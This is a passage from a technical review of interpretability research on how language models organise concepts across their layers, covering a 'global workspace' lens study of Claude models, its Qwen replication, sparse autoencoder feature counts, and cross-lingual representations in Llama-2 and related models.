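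Another result at the band's lower boundary comes from the model's weights alone, without the lens. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues measured how unevenly the attention heads in neighbouring layers respond to the directions that the layer's MLP neurons write to. An uneven response means that particular heads are tuned to those directions. The unevenness rose moderately at the start of the band and soon fell back. This supports the idea that the network's organization changes there, but it doesn't show that the change involves concepts.

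### How later blocks use lens directions

A concept is useful for reasoning if many later components can read it. To test this, the researchers passed single directions through the next layer's MLP block and compared the output size with that of random directions. Before the band, lens directions had about the same effect as random ones. Their effect rose to roughly ten times that level inside the band and fell in the final layers. The effect of directions written by individual neurons stayed near the random level throughout.

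Individual neurons showed a similar pattern. The researchers compared each neuron with a pool of candidates, half of them lens directions and half the weights of neurons in adjacent layers. The closest match was a lens direction for about 15 percent of neurons before the band and 60 to 65 percent inside it. Reading from the J-space was strongest early in the band, and writing to it was strongest late.

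Some of this could result from how the lens selects its directions, since a direction can hardly have a large average effect on the output if later blocks do not use it. The comparison is stronger evidence about where the effect occurs than about whether lens directions are special.

Gurnee and colleagues selected the 1 percent of attention heads in the band that best copied lens directions from one token position to another. Most of these heads were in the first half of the band. Switching them off changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for randomly chosen heads from the same layers. But when the researchers planted a concept and asked Claude to report it, switching off the selected heads lowered the success rate from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off the random heads caused no drop. The selected heads therefore matter much more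 for carrying a planted concept to the place where Claude reports it than for ordinary text prediction.

### How many concepts fit

To estimate how much the J-space holds, the researchers rebuilt each hidden state from a growing number of lens directions. They stopped when adding another direction helped less than adding a random one would. The number of directions was near zero in the first third of the layers and had a median of about 25 in the band. These directions explain at most 10 percent of the variance, after subtracting what random directions would explain.

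Twenty-five directions may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After Claude read the single word "shark", the lens listed related words such as "whale", "swimming" and "submarine", which could all belong to one thought about the sea. Dehaene and Naccache argue that this redundancy inflates the count, since several tokens may describe different aspects of one object or scene.

Experiments with lists of 80 words give a more useful estimate. At each comma, Gurnee and colleagues counted a word as present if it reached the top 25 tokens at any layer of the band. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words already read were present at any comma, and that number didn't grow as the list went on. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present after the first few words, including ones Claude had not read yet, so the lens was picking up the category rather than a memory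 of each word. When a list of animals changed to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals.

The count of six comes from combining layers. At 79 percent depth alone, only one or two unrelated words were present, so different layers must hold different words at the same position. Someone who searches for a concept in only one layer may therefore miss a word that is easy to read a few layers away. A word that disappears from the lens may also still be available to the model, because attention can retrieve the earlier hidden state in which it was active.

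The capacity limit also depends on the task. When Claude had to copy a sentence while thinking about both citrus fruits and farm animals, the two topics often appeared at the same token. If one was present, the other was present 46 percent of the time, close to the 53 percent in a control that compared separate prompts. When Claude had to think about citrus fruits while working out 3² − 2, the fruit and the answer shared a token only 9 percent of the time, against 29 percent in the control. Calculations seem to compete for space more than topics do, though the answer appeared somewhere in the response only moderately less often, on 72 percent of trials instead of 95 percent.

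### Intermediate results at successive depths

If the middle layers carry out reasoning in steps, the result of an earlier step should appear at a lower layer than the result of a later one. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, with the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The model has to add 4 and 17 to get 21, double that to get 42, and add 7 to get 49.

None of the three numbers, 21, 42 and 49, was readable in the first third of the layers. Their ranks in the lens rose together through the early part of the band, then separated at around 71 percent depth, where 21 reached first place. The number 42 reached first place about eight percentage points deeper, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

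The researchers repeated the test with patching that did not use the lens. For each intermediate result, they averaged the hidden states over many prompts in which it had its true value, and again over prompts in which it had another value. They then added the difference to the hidden state at a single layer:

h(l) → h(l) + [average of h(l) with the new value] − [average of h(l) with the true value]

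Patching in a replacement for 21 changed the answer at about 71 percent depth, but not at earlier or later layers. Replacing 42 worked at about 79 percent, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers. Replacement may have failed at earlier layers because the model had not yet computed the number there, so the two averages barely differed. At later layers, the model had probably already used the number in the next step, so changing it no longer mattered.

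This is strong evidence of ordered steps, because the lens and the patching agree. But it covers only one type of problem in one model, and the steps occupy only the upper part of the band. A gap of eight percentage points is only two sampled layers. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda finds the ordering particularly convincing but notes that sampling makes it less clear how sharply the steps separate.

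Further tests on Sonnet 4.5 show which parts of the sum pass through the J-space. The researchers traced how lens directions influence one another and found a direction for "doubled" between those for 21 and 42. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 also made 70 much more likely, since 63 + 7 = 70, while replacing 21 with 63 made 133 more likely, since 63 × 2 + 7 = 133. The effect of 63 depended on which step it replaced, so later layers must have continued the calculation with it.

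But swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect. The model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space and place only its result there. The band may therefore hold the results of some calculations that happen elsewhere.

### Facts with an unspoken link

Two-hop questions test the same idea with facts. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model must get from champagne to France and then to Paris. In 50 such questions, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the unspoken link (France in this example) for another concept of the same type. The model's answer then matched the new link in 54 percent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This result and the earlier finding that swapping the link takes effect at a lower depth than swapping the answer make it likely that Claude often uses the unspoken concept as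 a separate step.

A lens direction might succeed in these swaps because the researchers chose it for its effect on words. They therefore tested a second representation of each link, made by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied the same concept with different clues instead of using lens directions. They split this average into a part inside the J-space, which held about 10 to 15 percent of the variance, and a remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61 percent of trials, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28 percent. The remainder's rate fell to 6 percent when they also held the concept's J-space content at its original value. The small part that the lens can read therefore accounts for most of the swaps' effect on the answers to these questions.

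The results vary more for concepts that the prompt names. In another test, the researchers swapped a word such as "France" for "China" and checked whether the answers about the country's capital, language and continent changed to match. The swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. Overall, it worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. The failures with numbers fit the arithmetic result, since the 4 and 17 that resisted swapping were also in the prompt. Claude may use small numbers without placing them in the J-space, or it may represent them along different directions from the lens's.

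### What breaks without the J-space

To see which tasks depend on the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token position in every layer of a chosen range. They widened the range to make the ablation heavier. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply prevent the model from saying its answer.

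Even the heavy ablation barely affected multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, grammar judgements, or questions whose answers the model could copy from a passage. But it reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to near zero. It also made the model much worse at analogies, translation, summaries, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets. On these tasks, the ablated Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did without ablation. The damage on school mathematics problems was much smaller if the model wrote out its working. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't have to hold an intermediate result in the J-space once it has written it down.

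On ordinary documents, the ablation changed most predictions relatively little. Those it did change often depended on context the model had to infer. In one example, the prediction depended on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without the J-space content, the model still produced a plausible but more generic continuation.

The ablation clearly damaged inference, but the contrast between tasks may also have another cause. Most of the tasks the model could still do have short answers that appear in the prompt or come from a small set. Most of the tasks it failed require it to produce words of its own, sometimes many. The ablation left in place words likely to come next, but it could remove words the model was preparing to say later, such as the rhyme at the end of a line. An early mistake in a long answer can also cause further mistakes. These differences in answer format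 can't explain everything, because the model also failed two-hop questions, which have short answers. Comparing short-answer tasks that differ only in how much inference they need would measure the damage to inference more cleanly.

### From a held concept to the next word

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the lens at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly". At intermediate layers it showed "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking", and "orange" ranked first over a range of layers. In the final layers, the top token became "edly", which completes the word. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", and finally "edly" again.

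Claude copied the sentence correctly, so "orange" can't be a prediction of the next token. It is a good example of an unspoken concept in the band. The switch to "edly" at the end is weaker evidence about the model, because the lens would shift towards the next token there anyway. "Orange" might also still be present in the hidden state after the switch, with a lower score than "edly".

An ablation experiment shows that the preparation to speak begins well before 92 percent depth. The researchers wrote sentences that implied a concept, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. They asked Claude to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the "France" direction between 75 and 92 percent depth made Claude less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it between 38 and 54 percent left Claude able to name France, but made it about five times as likely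 to say "France" when asked for a different country.

The lower part of the band therefore seems to hold the concept in a form that Claude can use to rule out an answer, while the upper part is already linked to saying it. These results come from 63 items, and removing another concept of the same type caused a much smaller increase in mistakes. They suggest that the upper boundary looks more like the end of a gradual change in function within the band than the start of a separate stage, which fits the slow rise in next-token accuracy. The researchers drew this boundary partly after the fact, and they sometimes found next-token predictions inside the band.

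### The replication on Qwen

Anthropic invited a commentary by Dehaene and Naccache and a review by Nanda, and published both in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, also worked with two junior researchers to repeat several of the original paper's experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, which has 64 layers. They built their lens from 25 sequences of 128 tokens.

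The CKA comparison again showed blocks of similar layers, but they were less distinct. Nanda thought the middle looked like two or three overlapping bands, which would make four or five in the whole model. This is better evidence for an organized middle region than for one uniform workspace. It is also evidence against expecting other models to share the boundaries at 38 and 92 percent.

The experiments on concepts had mixed results:

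| Test on Qwen | Result |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept the model is about to name | Weak positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Concepts shared between languages, and misspelled words | Replicated |
| Two-hop facts | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the link |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The two-hop result matters most for the question of depth. On Claude, the link mattered at lower layers than the answer, which suggested two steps. Nanda did not find this ordering on Qwen. He suspects the questions were too easy. A model might represent "Paris" as roughly a general French quality plus "capital city" and combine the two in parallel, without a separate step for "France". Swapping "France" would still change the answer, because it would also change the French quality.

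Nanda acknowledges that the failure on arithmetic could come from a mistake in the replication or from Qwen's weaker ability. Either way, the evidence that intermediate results appear in order comes mainly from Claude. Nanda is convinced that models have a space for intermediate concepts, but he is less sure about the details of its structure, including the layer boundaries, and whether they hold in other models.

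His team also found that on Qwen, after a line such as "the drummer boy marched in line" followed by a line break, the lens listed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean", and then "song" or "poem". When added text made the meaning clear, the "what does it mean" tokens were less common and the genre appeared earlier. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognize puns and rhymes, but ablating them had little effect. This preliminary finding suggests that the middle layers may represent the need to interpret a text as well as the interpretation.

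### Whether the names fit

The name "sensory" fits least well. In the brain, vision and hearing have their own circuits, which process different kinds of input before contributing to anything shared. A transformer has no such division, since its early layers are built the same way as its later ones. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they found no clearly separable input processors. Most of their evidence about the first third of the layers shows only that the lens detects little there. The experiment with mixed countries is their main positive evidence that these layers settle what the input is.

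"Workspace" describes a function better than it describes a group of layers. Dehaene and Naccache point out that the architecture starts with no separation between specialized modules and a shared workspace. Even after training, the J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else. The band also handles much processing that doesn't depend on the J-space, such as continuing a Spanish text in Spanish. Calling these the workspace layers is reasonable if it means that the shared concepts are readable there, but the layers aren't used only for reasoning.

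"Motor" is a fair name for the last layers, since they have to produce a token. But it is misleading if it implies that Claude starts preparing what to say only there, because removing "France" earlier, at 75 to 92 percent depth, already makes Claude less likely to say it.

A transformer also differs from the brain in the directions that information can travel. In the theory that Dehaene and Naccache helped develop, the workspace sends its contents back to the specialized processors through recurrent loops. They suggest that a transformer's successive layers may partly take the place of these loops. But a concept that forms at 60 percent depth can reach only higher layers, both at its own position and at later ones. The early layers can't receive it during the same pass, and can respond to it only after the model has written a token that reflects it.

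## Sparse features counted layer by layer

Lenses describe a hidden state using tokens from the model's vocabulary, so they can miss concepts that have no single token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this limit by learning its own set of directions, called features, from a large sample of hidden states. Researchers can then count how many features of each kind appear at each layer. These counts generally show that early features respond to text the model has already read and late features affect the text it is about to produce, but the results are less clear for the middle layers.

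### Splitting a hidden state into features

An SAE is a small network that researchers train separately from the language model, usually one for each layer. Its encoder turns a hidden state h into a longer list of feature strengths, a, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

a = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · a + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the vectors b. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The function σ sets most strengths to zero. One common choice, JumpReLU, leaves a strength unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise makes it zero. Training then minimizes

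|h − ĥ|² + λ × (number of active features)

where a larger λ means fewer active features.

Suppose hidden states have two dimensions and the SAE has three features: "Italy" at (1, 0), "France" at (0, 1) and "wine" at (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions, the state (1.2, 1.6) gives strengths of 1.2, 1.6 and 2. With a threshold of 1.7, only "wine" stays active, and the decoder returns the original state, 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). A mixture of "Italy" and "France" would rebuild it equally well, but the penalty is lower with one active feature. Preferring fewer active features lets an SAE separate more features than there are dimensions. It also assumes that the model itself used the fewest features, since only "wine" would stay active even if the model had combined the two countries.

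### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

The features are unlabeled. To interpret one, a researcher can collect the texts in which it is most active and look for what they share, or apply the logit lens to its column of W_dec to list the tokens it most directly promotes.

A feature's input-based and output-based labels can differ. For example, a feature might be active at the second "the" in "The barber washed the" and promote "hair". Its label could be "texts about barbers" based on its inputs, or "the next word is hair" based on its outputs. If a late layer has many such features, input-based labels make it appear to be a layer for understanding the text, while output-based labels make it appear to be a layer for choosing words.

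Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature a separate score for each role. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature. The input score uses up to 100 texts in which the feature is strongly active. It is the share of the most strongly activating tokens that appear among those 20. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and greatly increased the feature's strength. They then took whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranked highest and calculated

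(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is this value minus the same value without the increase.

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, a feature at layer 8 is strongly active on "primary", and its token list contains variants of that word. It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues greatly increased its strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 has "hair" in its token list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Increasing its strength moderately made the model write about a girl with messy hair.

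They scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B, and found this pattern:

| Relative depth | Typical input score | Typical output score |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50% | High | Near zero |
| Between 50% and 66% | Low | Low |
| 66–100% | Near zero | High |

Features in the middle layers could score low because they represent unspoken concepts. In the prompt about the boot-shaped country, a feature for Italy would be active on "boot" but have "Italy" in its token list, so its input score would be low. Increasing it after "In my experience," might affect later reasoning without making "Italy" the next word, so its output score could be low too. But a feature with no clear meaning would also score low on both, as would one whose direction the logit lens misreads. Arad and colleagues suggest only that these features may play intermediate roles.

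Part of the pattern in the early and late layers follows from the method. After the last layer, only the unembedding remains, so strengthening a feature there has to promote the tokens on its list. Gemma models use the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding, so an early feature that responds to an input word will tend to have that word on its list. Input scores may be lower in the early layers of models with separate matrices.

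Depth is only a rough guide to what a feature does. When Arad and colleagues steered with features from only the later layers, the generated texts contained about 0.8 tokens from the feature's list on average. Keeping only the features with the highest output scores raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, so the later layers also contain many features with little direct effect on the next word. A few features both respond to particular words in the input and affect which word the model writes next. One at layer 18 is active on "contact", but increasing it makes the model write "lenses", a word that often follows.

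Most SAE studies focus on features that are rarely active. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studied the frequently active ones, which some researchers had suspected were training artifacts. These features shift from structural in early layers to semantic in middle layers and output signals in the last layers. This pattern fits the three-part picture better than the Gemma 2 scores do, but it applies to an unusual group of features.

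### Surface patterns and topics in an older model

Before SAEs became common, researchers labelled the individual neurons of the MLP blocks. An MLP block computes

MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Each neuron has a key, one row of K, which determines what activates it, and a value, one row of V, which it adds to the residual stream when active. Researchers can therefore study a neuron's inputs and outputs separately, as they do with an SAE feature.

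In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. Graduate students then examined the 25 text openings that most activated each neuron. They found mostly surface patterns in layers 1 to 9, such as texts ending in "substitutes", and more semantic patterns in layers 10 to 16, such as texts about television shows with no clear similarity in wording. In a separate test on 1,600 neurons, removing the last word of a text changed the activations less in the upper layers, which supported this result.

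Geva and colleagues also converted each neuron's value into a ranking of tokens and compared the top token with the actual next word in the text that activated the neuron most. Through layer 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11, the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, compared with 0.0004 percent for random guesses. The same upper layers that seem to respond to meaning in their inputs therefore also seem to predict the next word through their outputs. Neurons in the lower layers could still affect predictions despite their near-zero match rate. Geva and colleagues point out that these layers may represent words in a form that the unembedding can't decode.

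These results describe one small model, and the students could choose only between "shallow" and "semantic". The 2025 scores for Gemma 2 separate features that directly promote words from features that do neither job clearly, a distinction this experiment couldn't make.

### Neurons that join word pieces

Under the detokenization hypothesis, early layers have the more specific job of combining the pieces of split words. Researchers proposed it in 2022, after finding early neurons that responded to the end of a split word, such as "arian" in "Libertarian". They also found late neurons that do the reverse. One is active on "st" and promotes "rag", which helps the model write "stragglers" one piece at a time. If we looked only at its input, this neuron would seem to be a detector of word pieces.

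*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) looked for neurons that detect 21 compound terms, such as "social security", whose meanings differ from those of their separate words. It studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Many neurons in early layers distinguished a compound from its parts almost perfectly, but each also responded to many unrelated phrases.

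A group of neurons can identify a phrase that none of them identifies alone. Suppose "social security" activates three neurons at a strength of 1 each, and every unrelated phrase activates only one of them, at a strength of 2. The activations add up to 3 for "social security" and 2 for any unrelated phrase, so the sum distinguishes them even though each neuron responds more strongly to something else. In Pythia 1B, adding the activations of three neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations.

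The neurons' weights suggest that the first quarter of the layers relies much more on such overlapping codes than later layers do. Neurons for broader properties, such as whether a text is in French or the programming language Go, were mostly in the middle layers and seemed to respond to one property each. Their importance depended on model size. Switching off one French neuron raised the prediction loss on French text by 8 percent in the smallest model but by only 0.2 percent in the largest.

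The 2023 results also show why labels based on a few examples can mislead. Someone who looked only at a neuron's 20 strongest activations could miss most of the phrases it responds to. SAEs are meant to solve this problem by separating the overlapping codes, but labeling an SAE feature from its strongest examples has the same weakness.

### Noun features in Gemma 3 4B

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) mainly compare how people and language models describe abstract words, but they also count SAE features in the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. They chose 426 nouns and had another model write ten riddle-like sentences leading up to each one. One sentence for "surprise" describes friends who seem to have forgotten a birthday but then jump out of the dark, and it ends "they have planned a". The noun is left out, so at the last token Gemma is about to produce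 it.

At that token, they recorded the strength of every feature and took each feature's median over the noun's sentences. A median above zero means the feature was active in at least half of those sentences. About 1,500 features had a median above zero for a noun at layer 17, halfway through the model. The number rose quickly to about 3,500 at layer 24, or 71 percent depth, and stayed there.

Chlapanis and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the model is starting to select its next word. They suggest that up to layers 15 to 17 it mostly encodes the words it has already processed, so few features relate to the next one. They also counted features that responded to at least five nouns from one category, such as social or sensory words. This number rose slightly after layer 15, then stayed flat until it jumped in the last layer. They suggest that these features reflect the general theme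 of the sentence, which the model can represent without selecting a particular noun.

Chlapanis and colleagues describe the larger count both as features that responded to at least one noun and as features that responded to only one, so it is not entirely clear what it contains. They also note that some of these features may have fired randomly. Random firing would matter mainly for frequently active features. A feature that fires at random on 10 percent of tokens has about an even chance of passing the test for at least one of the 426 nouns, while one that fires on 1 percent has about a one in 100,000 chance.

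A larger problem is that ten sentences about the same noun also share a topic. A feature for parties could be active in most of the sentences about "surprise" even if it had nothing to do with choosing the next word. The count would then probably include many features for concepts that the sentences imply. The Jacobian lens gives some reason to expect this, since it ranked the unspoken concept "Spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of the same model.

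In the riddles, the implied concept and the next word are the same, so the experiment can't show which one causes the rise. Researchers could add a word to the end of each sentence, as in "they have planned a very", so that "surprise" is no longer a likely next word. Features that stayed active would be more likely to represent the implied concept. Chlapanis and colleagues treat their SAE results as exploratory.

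### Tracing a concept from layer to layer

The counts so far treat each layer separately. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) linked features across the layers of Gemma 2 2B. They used prompts that combine a concept with a relation, such as "The capital city of China is", after three examples with other countries. At each token, they kept the five strongest features in every layer. They connected two features in neighbouring layers if the correlation between their strengths across the prompt's tokens was above 0.9. They then removed features that are active on more than 1 percent of ordinary tokens. The remaining features formed separate groups, which they call components.

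Many of these components affect the model's answers. When Deng and colleagues removed the China component and strengthened the one for Nigeria, the model answered a question about China's capital with "Abuja". Replacing one concept with another worked in 96 percent of trials with countries, 75 percent with words to translate and 48 percent with verbs. Replacing the relation worked in 93 percent of trials with countries and 98 percent with translations, but only 23 percent with verbs.

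The components for China and the word "love" spanned nearly all the layers, while those for Nigeria and "red" were concentrated in the early to middle layers. Eight of the ten country components and all the word and verb components began in the first layer. Most relation components, such as "capital city" or "translate into French", covered only the last quarter to half of the model. Some relation components for changing verbs covered more of it but still had more features in later layers.

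Deng and colleagues suggest that the model represents concrete entities early and abstract relations later. The country components do start in early layers, but this is weak evidence about concepts because the prompt names the country. A component could start in the first layer with a feature that recognizes the word "China" and represents nothing else about the country.

The relation components may partly be output features. The prompt contains the words "capital city", so the model could recognize them early too, but Deng and colleagues chose components partly by how much removing them changed the answer, which favours features that affect the output. When they removed the capital-city component, the model gave more probability to "China" and less to "Beijing", as expected if the component leads the final layers to produce a city. In a small Llama model, Bogdan's probes could detect whether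 two items were related in the first half of the layers. Models may therefore recognize a relation well before they use one to select an answer, though the two studies used different models and kinds of relations.

Deng and colleagues link features by correlation, which also makes the span of a component hard to interpret. If two features are active only at the token "China", their correlation is exactly 1, even if one represents the name and the other represents East Asian politics. A component that spans 20 layers may therefore contain several related concepts instead of one that persists.

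### Problems with counting features

An SAE at layer 10 and another at layer 20 learn their features separately. The first might have one feature for Italy, while the second has three, for Italian food, Italian football and Italy as a country. The number of Italy features would triple even if the model represented Italy equally well at both layers. The number of active features can also depend on the sparsity penalty, so a rise from one layer to the next may partly reflect differences between the SAEs.

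Information stays in the residual stream until a later layer cancels it, so adding up the features of all the layers can count the same information many times. Deng and colleagues found that steering the country answers with only the most influential feature still worked in 83 percent of trials, compared with 96 percent for whole components. The remaining features help, but much of their information is probably repeated.

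A transcoder can reduce this repetition. It has the same sparse structure as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, so its features describe what the block adds, not content that passes through. Deng and colleagues tried transcoders on their translation prompts and recovered some language features that other researchers had found by hand, but steering worked in only about 27 percent of cases. Transcoders also leave out what the attention blocks add.

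Labels are another weak point, because language models write most of them. Deng and colleagues used descriptions that GPT-4o mini had written from the texts that activate each feature, and found them often unreliable. None of the components for Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some for "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland. They ended up selecting components partly by hand, based on how removing them changed the answer. Counting "country features" in each layer by searching the descriptions would carry these errors into the depth profile. The errors may not affect all layers equally, because descriptions based on inputs are least suitable for the later layers, where features are more likely to promote a word than to describe one.

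## The same meaning in different languages and images

Researchers can also test for abstraction without labelling any features. They keep the meaning of an input fixed, change its form, and check at which layers the hidden states become similar. An English sentence and its Chinese translation share almost no tokens, so most of the similarity between their hidden states must come from the model's computation. If the similarity rises after the early layers and falls before the last ones, the middle layers probably represent meaning in a way that depends less on wording.

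### Comparing translations layer by layer

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, ran this test on 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. At each layer, they took the hidden state at the last token of each sentence and computed the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The raw value is hard to interpret, because hidden states at one layer can point in similar directions whatever the text. They therefore subtracted a baseline:

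margin = [average similarity of translations] − [average similarity of unrelated sentences]

Suppose translations have a similarity of 0.95 at layer 2 and 0.70 at layer 15, while unrelated sentences have 0.93 and 0.40. The similarity between translations falls, but the gap between translations and unrelated sentences grows from 0.02 to 0.30, so the two are much easier to tell apart at layer 15.

Wu and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained mostly on English, Baichuan-2 mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM on a fairly balanced mixture of languages. The models' internal representations of a sentence and its translation were more similar than those of unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

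This baseline is lenient because translations share a topic as well as an exact meaning, so a model that represented only the topic, such as a trade deal, would also pass. Another of their experiments compares sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a formal notation that records who sold what to whom. For a stricter baseline, they swapped the two names in the notation, which changes the meaning but keeps every word. The correct notation was still closer to the sentence in every model except BLOOM, which did little better than chance. The other models' hidden states must therefore contain some information about who did what.

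### English words inside Llama-2

Similarity doesn't show what form the shared content takes. Earlier in 2024, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues had looked for words in the middle layers of Llama-2, whose training text was about 90 percent English and 0.13 percent Chinese (*Do Llamas Work in English?*). They used the logit lens because a tuned lens would tend to show the Chinese answer instead of an intermediate English word.

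Each of their prompts had one obvious next word, which clearly belonged to one language. Translation prompts gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. Cloze prompts described a missing word, for instance as something that grows in gardens and that people often give as a gift. In a third kind, the model only had to repeat a word. For Chinese, the researchers chose 139 words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could follow the probabilities of both versions through the layers.

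On the translation and cloze prompts, English appeared first in all three sizes of Llama-2. The 80-layer version had three phases when it translated into Chinese:

| Layers | Relative depth | Entropy of the lens's predictions | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 0–50% | About 14 bits | Neither |
| 41–70 | 50–88% | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | 88–100% | Low | Chinese |

Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens, so uniform predictions would have an entropy of log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits. Entropy in the first half is 14 bits, so the logit lens detects almost nothing there. The final switch is close to the upper boundary of Claude's workspace band, at about 92 percent. The first switch comes later than the band's lower boundary at 38 percent, but this difference may not be real because the logit lens tends to detect concepts late.

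### A translation step or a shared concept

The simplest interpretation is that Llama-2 translates "fleur" into "flower" and then translates "flower" into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues prefer another explanation, in which the middle layers represent concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words because English dominated the training. They support it with a measure called token energy:

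energy² = [average squared cosine between the hidden state and the token vectors] / [average squared cosine among the token vectors]

A hidden state identical to a typical token vector (a row of the unembedding) would have an energy of about 100 percent. In the 80-layer model, the energy stayed near 20 percent until about layer 70, even where the lens gave the English word a high probability. Most of the hidden state must therefore hold something else, which could include the context and the language to translate into.

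This is good evidence that the middle layers hold more than an English word. It is weaker evidence against a translation step, because the energy reached only about 30 percent even in the final phase, when the model was about to produce a Chinese word. By this measure, the last layers don't closely resemble Chinese words either.

English words with two meanings could provide a better test. "Spring" can mean a season or a metal coil, but French and Chinese have separate words for the two. If the model translates through the English word itself, it should sometimes translate the French word for the season as the Chinese word for the coil. Frequent mistakes like this would suggest that the model does translate through English. Their absence would be less informative, because attention can still retrieve the original French word.

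The tokenizer's vocabulary also seems to matter. When Llama-2 had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English, while for most other languages English still rose first. All the Chinese words in the test were single tokens, compared with 55 percent of the French, 43 percent of the German and 13 percent of the Russian words. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker when a language has its own token for the word. If so, some of the apparent preference for English could come from how the tokenizer splits words in other languages.

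### Whether English tokens have an advantage

In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda raises another concern about this kind of evidence. English tokens are more frequent in training, so their unembedding vectors may be longer. A token's score is

score = |token vector| × |hidden state| × cosine of the angle between them

A token with a longer vector gets more extreme scores, so it reaches the top of a ranking more often. Wendler and colleagues found that Llama-2's token vectors have a mean length of 1.52, with a standard deviation of 0.23. The softmax magnifies the effect of even this small spread. Suppose a hidden state is at the same angle to a Chinese and an English token. If the Chinese vector has a length of 1.52 and a score of 10, an English vector one standard deviation longer has a score of 10 × 1.75/1.52, or about 11.5. The English token is then e^1.5, or about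 4.5, times as probable as the Chinese one, even though the angles are equal. These figures cover all tokens together, so they don't show whether English tokens have longer vectors than Chinese ones.

Vector length can't explain the whole pattern. The logit lens uses the same unembedding at every layer, so any advantage English gets from longer vectors also exists at layer 80, where the Chinese word scores higher. The hidden state must therefore change direction between the two phases, though longer English vectors could exaggerate the English phase and delay its end. Length also doesn't explain why the lens gives "flower" rather than some other common English word.

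Evidence from Baichuan-2, a mostly Chinese model, only partly answers Nanda's objection. Wu and colleagues gave the model English text and found that its intermediate layers were closer to Chinese tokens and only its final layers were closer to English ones. This rules out a special role for English but not an effect of frequency, because Chinese tokens are the frequent ones in that model. The similarity of translated sentences is better evidence for shared meaning, since cosine similarity ignores vector length and the comparison doesn't use the unembedding. But it can't show that the shared form is closer to English. Nanda's objection therefore applies more to the claim about English than to the claim that the middle layers share meaning across languages.

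In another experiment, Wu and colleagues used the logit lens to look for the grammatical roles "agent", "recipient" and "theme" in Llama-3, and "agent" nearly always had the highest probability. After they subtracted each role's average probability at the same layer, the correct role ranked first. Subtracting the average scores of English and Chinese tokens in the same way would test Nanda's concern fairly directly.

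Nanda thinks the evidence as a whole suggests that Claude represents concepts in English by default. He suspects that models from China use a mixture of Chinese and English.

### Models without a dominant language

A representation shared across languages doesn't need to resemble any of them. In BLOOM's intermediate layers, the logit lens showed no clearly dominant language, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. But in those layers, the representations of translations were more similar to each other than those of unrelated sentences. A researcher who used only the lens might have concluded that BLOOM had no shared representation.

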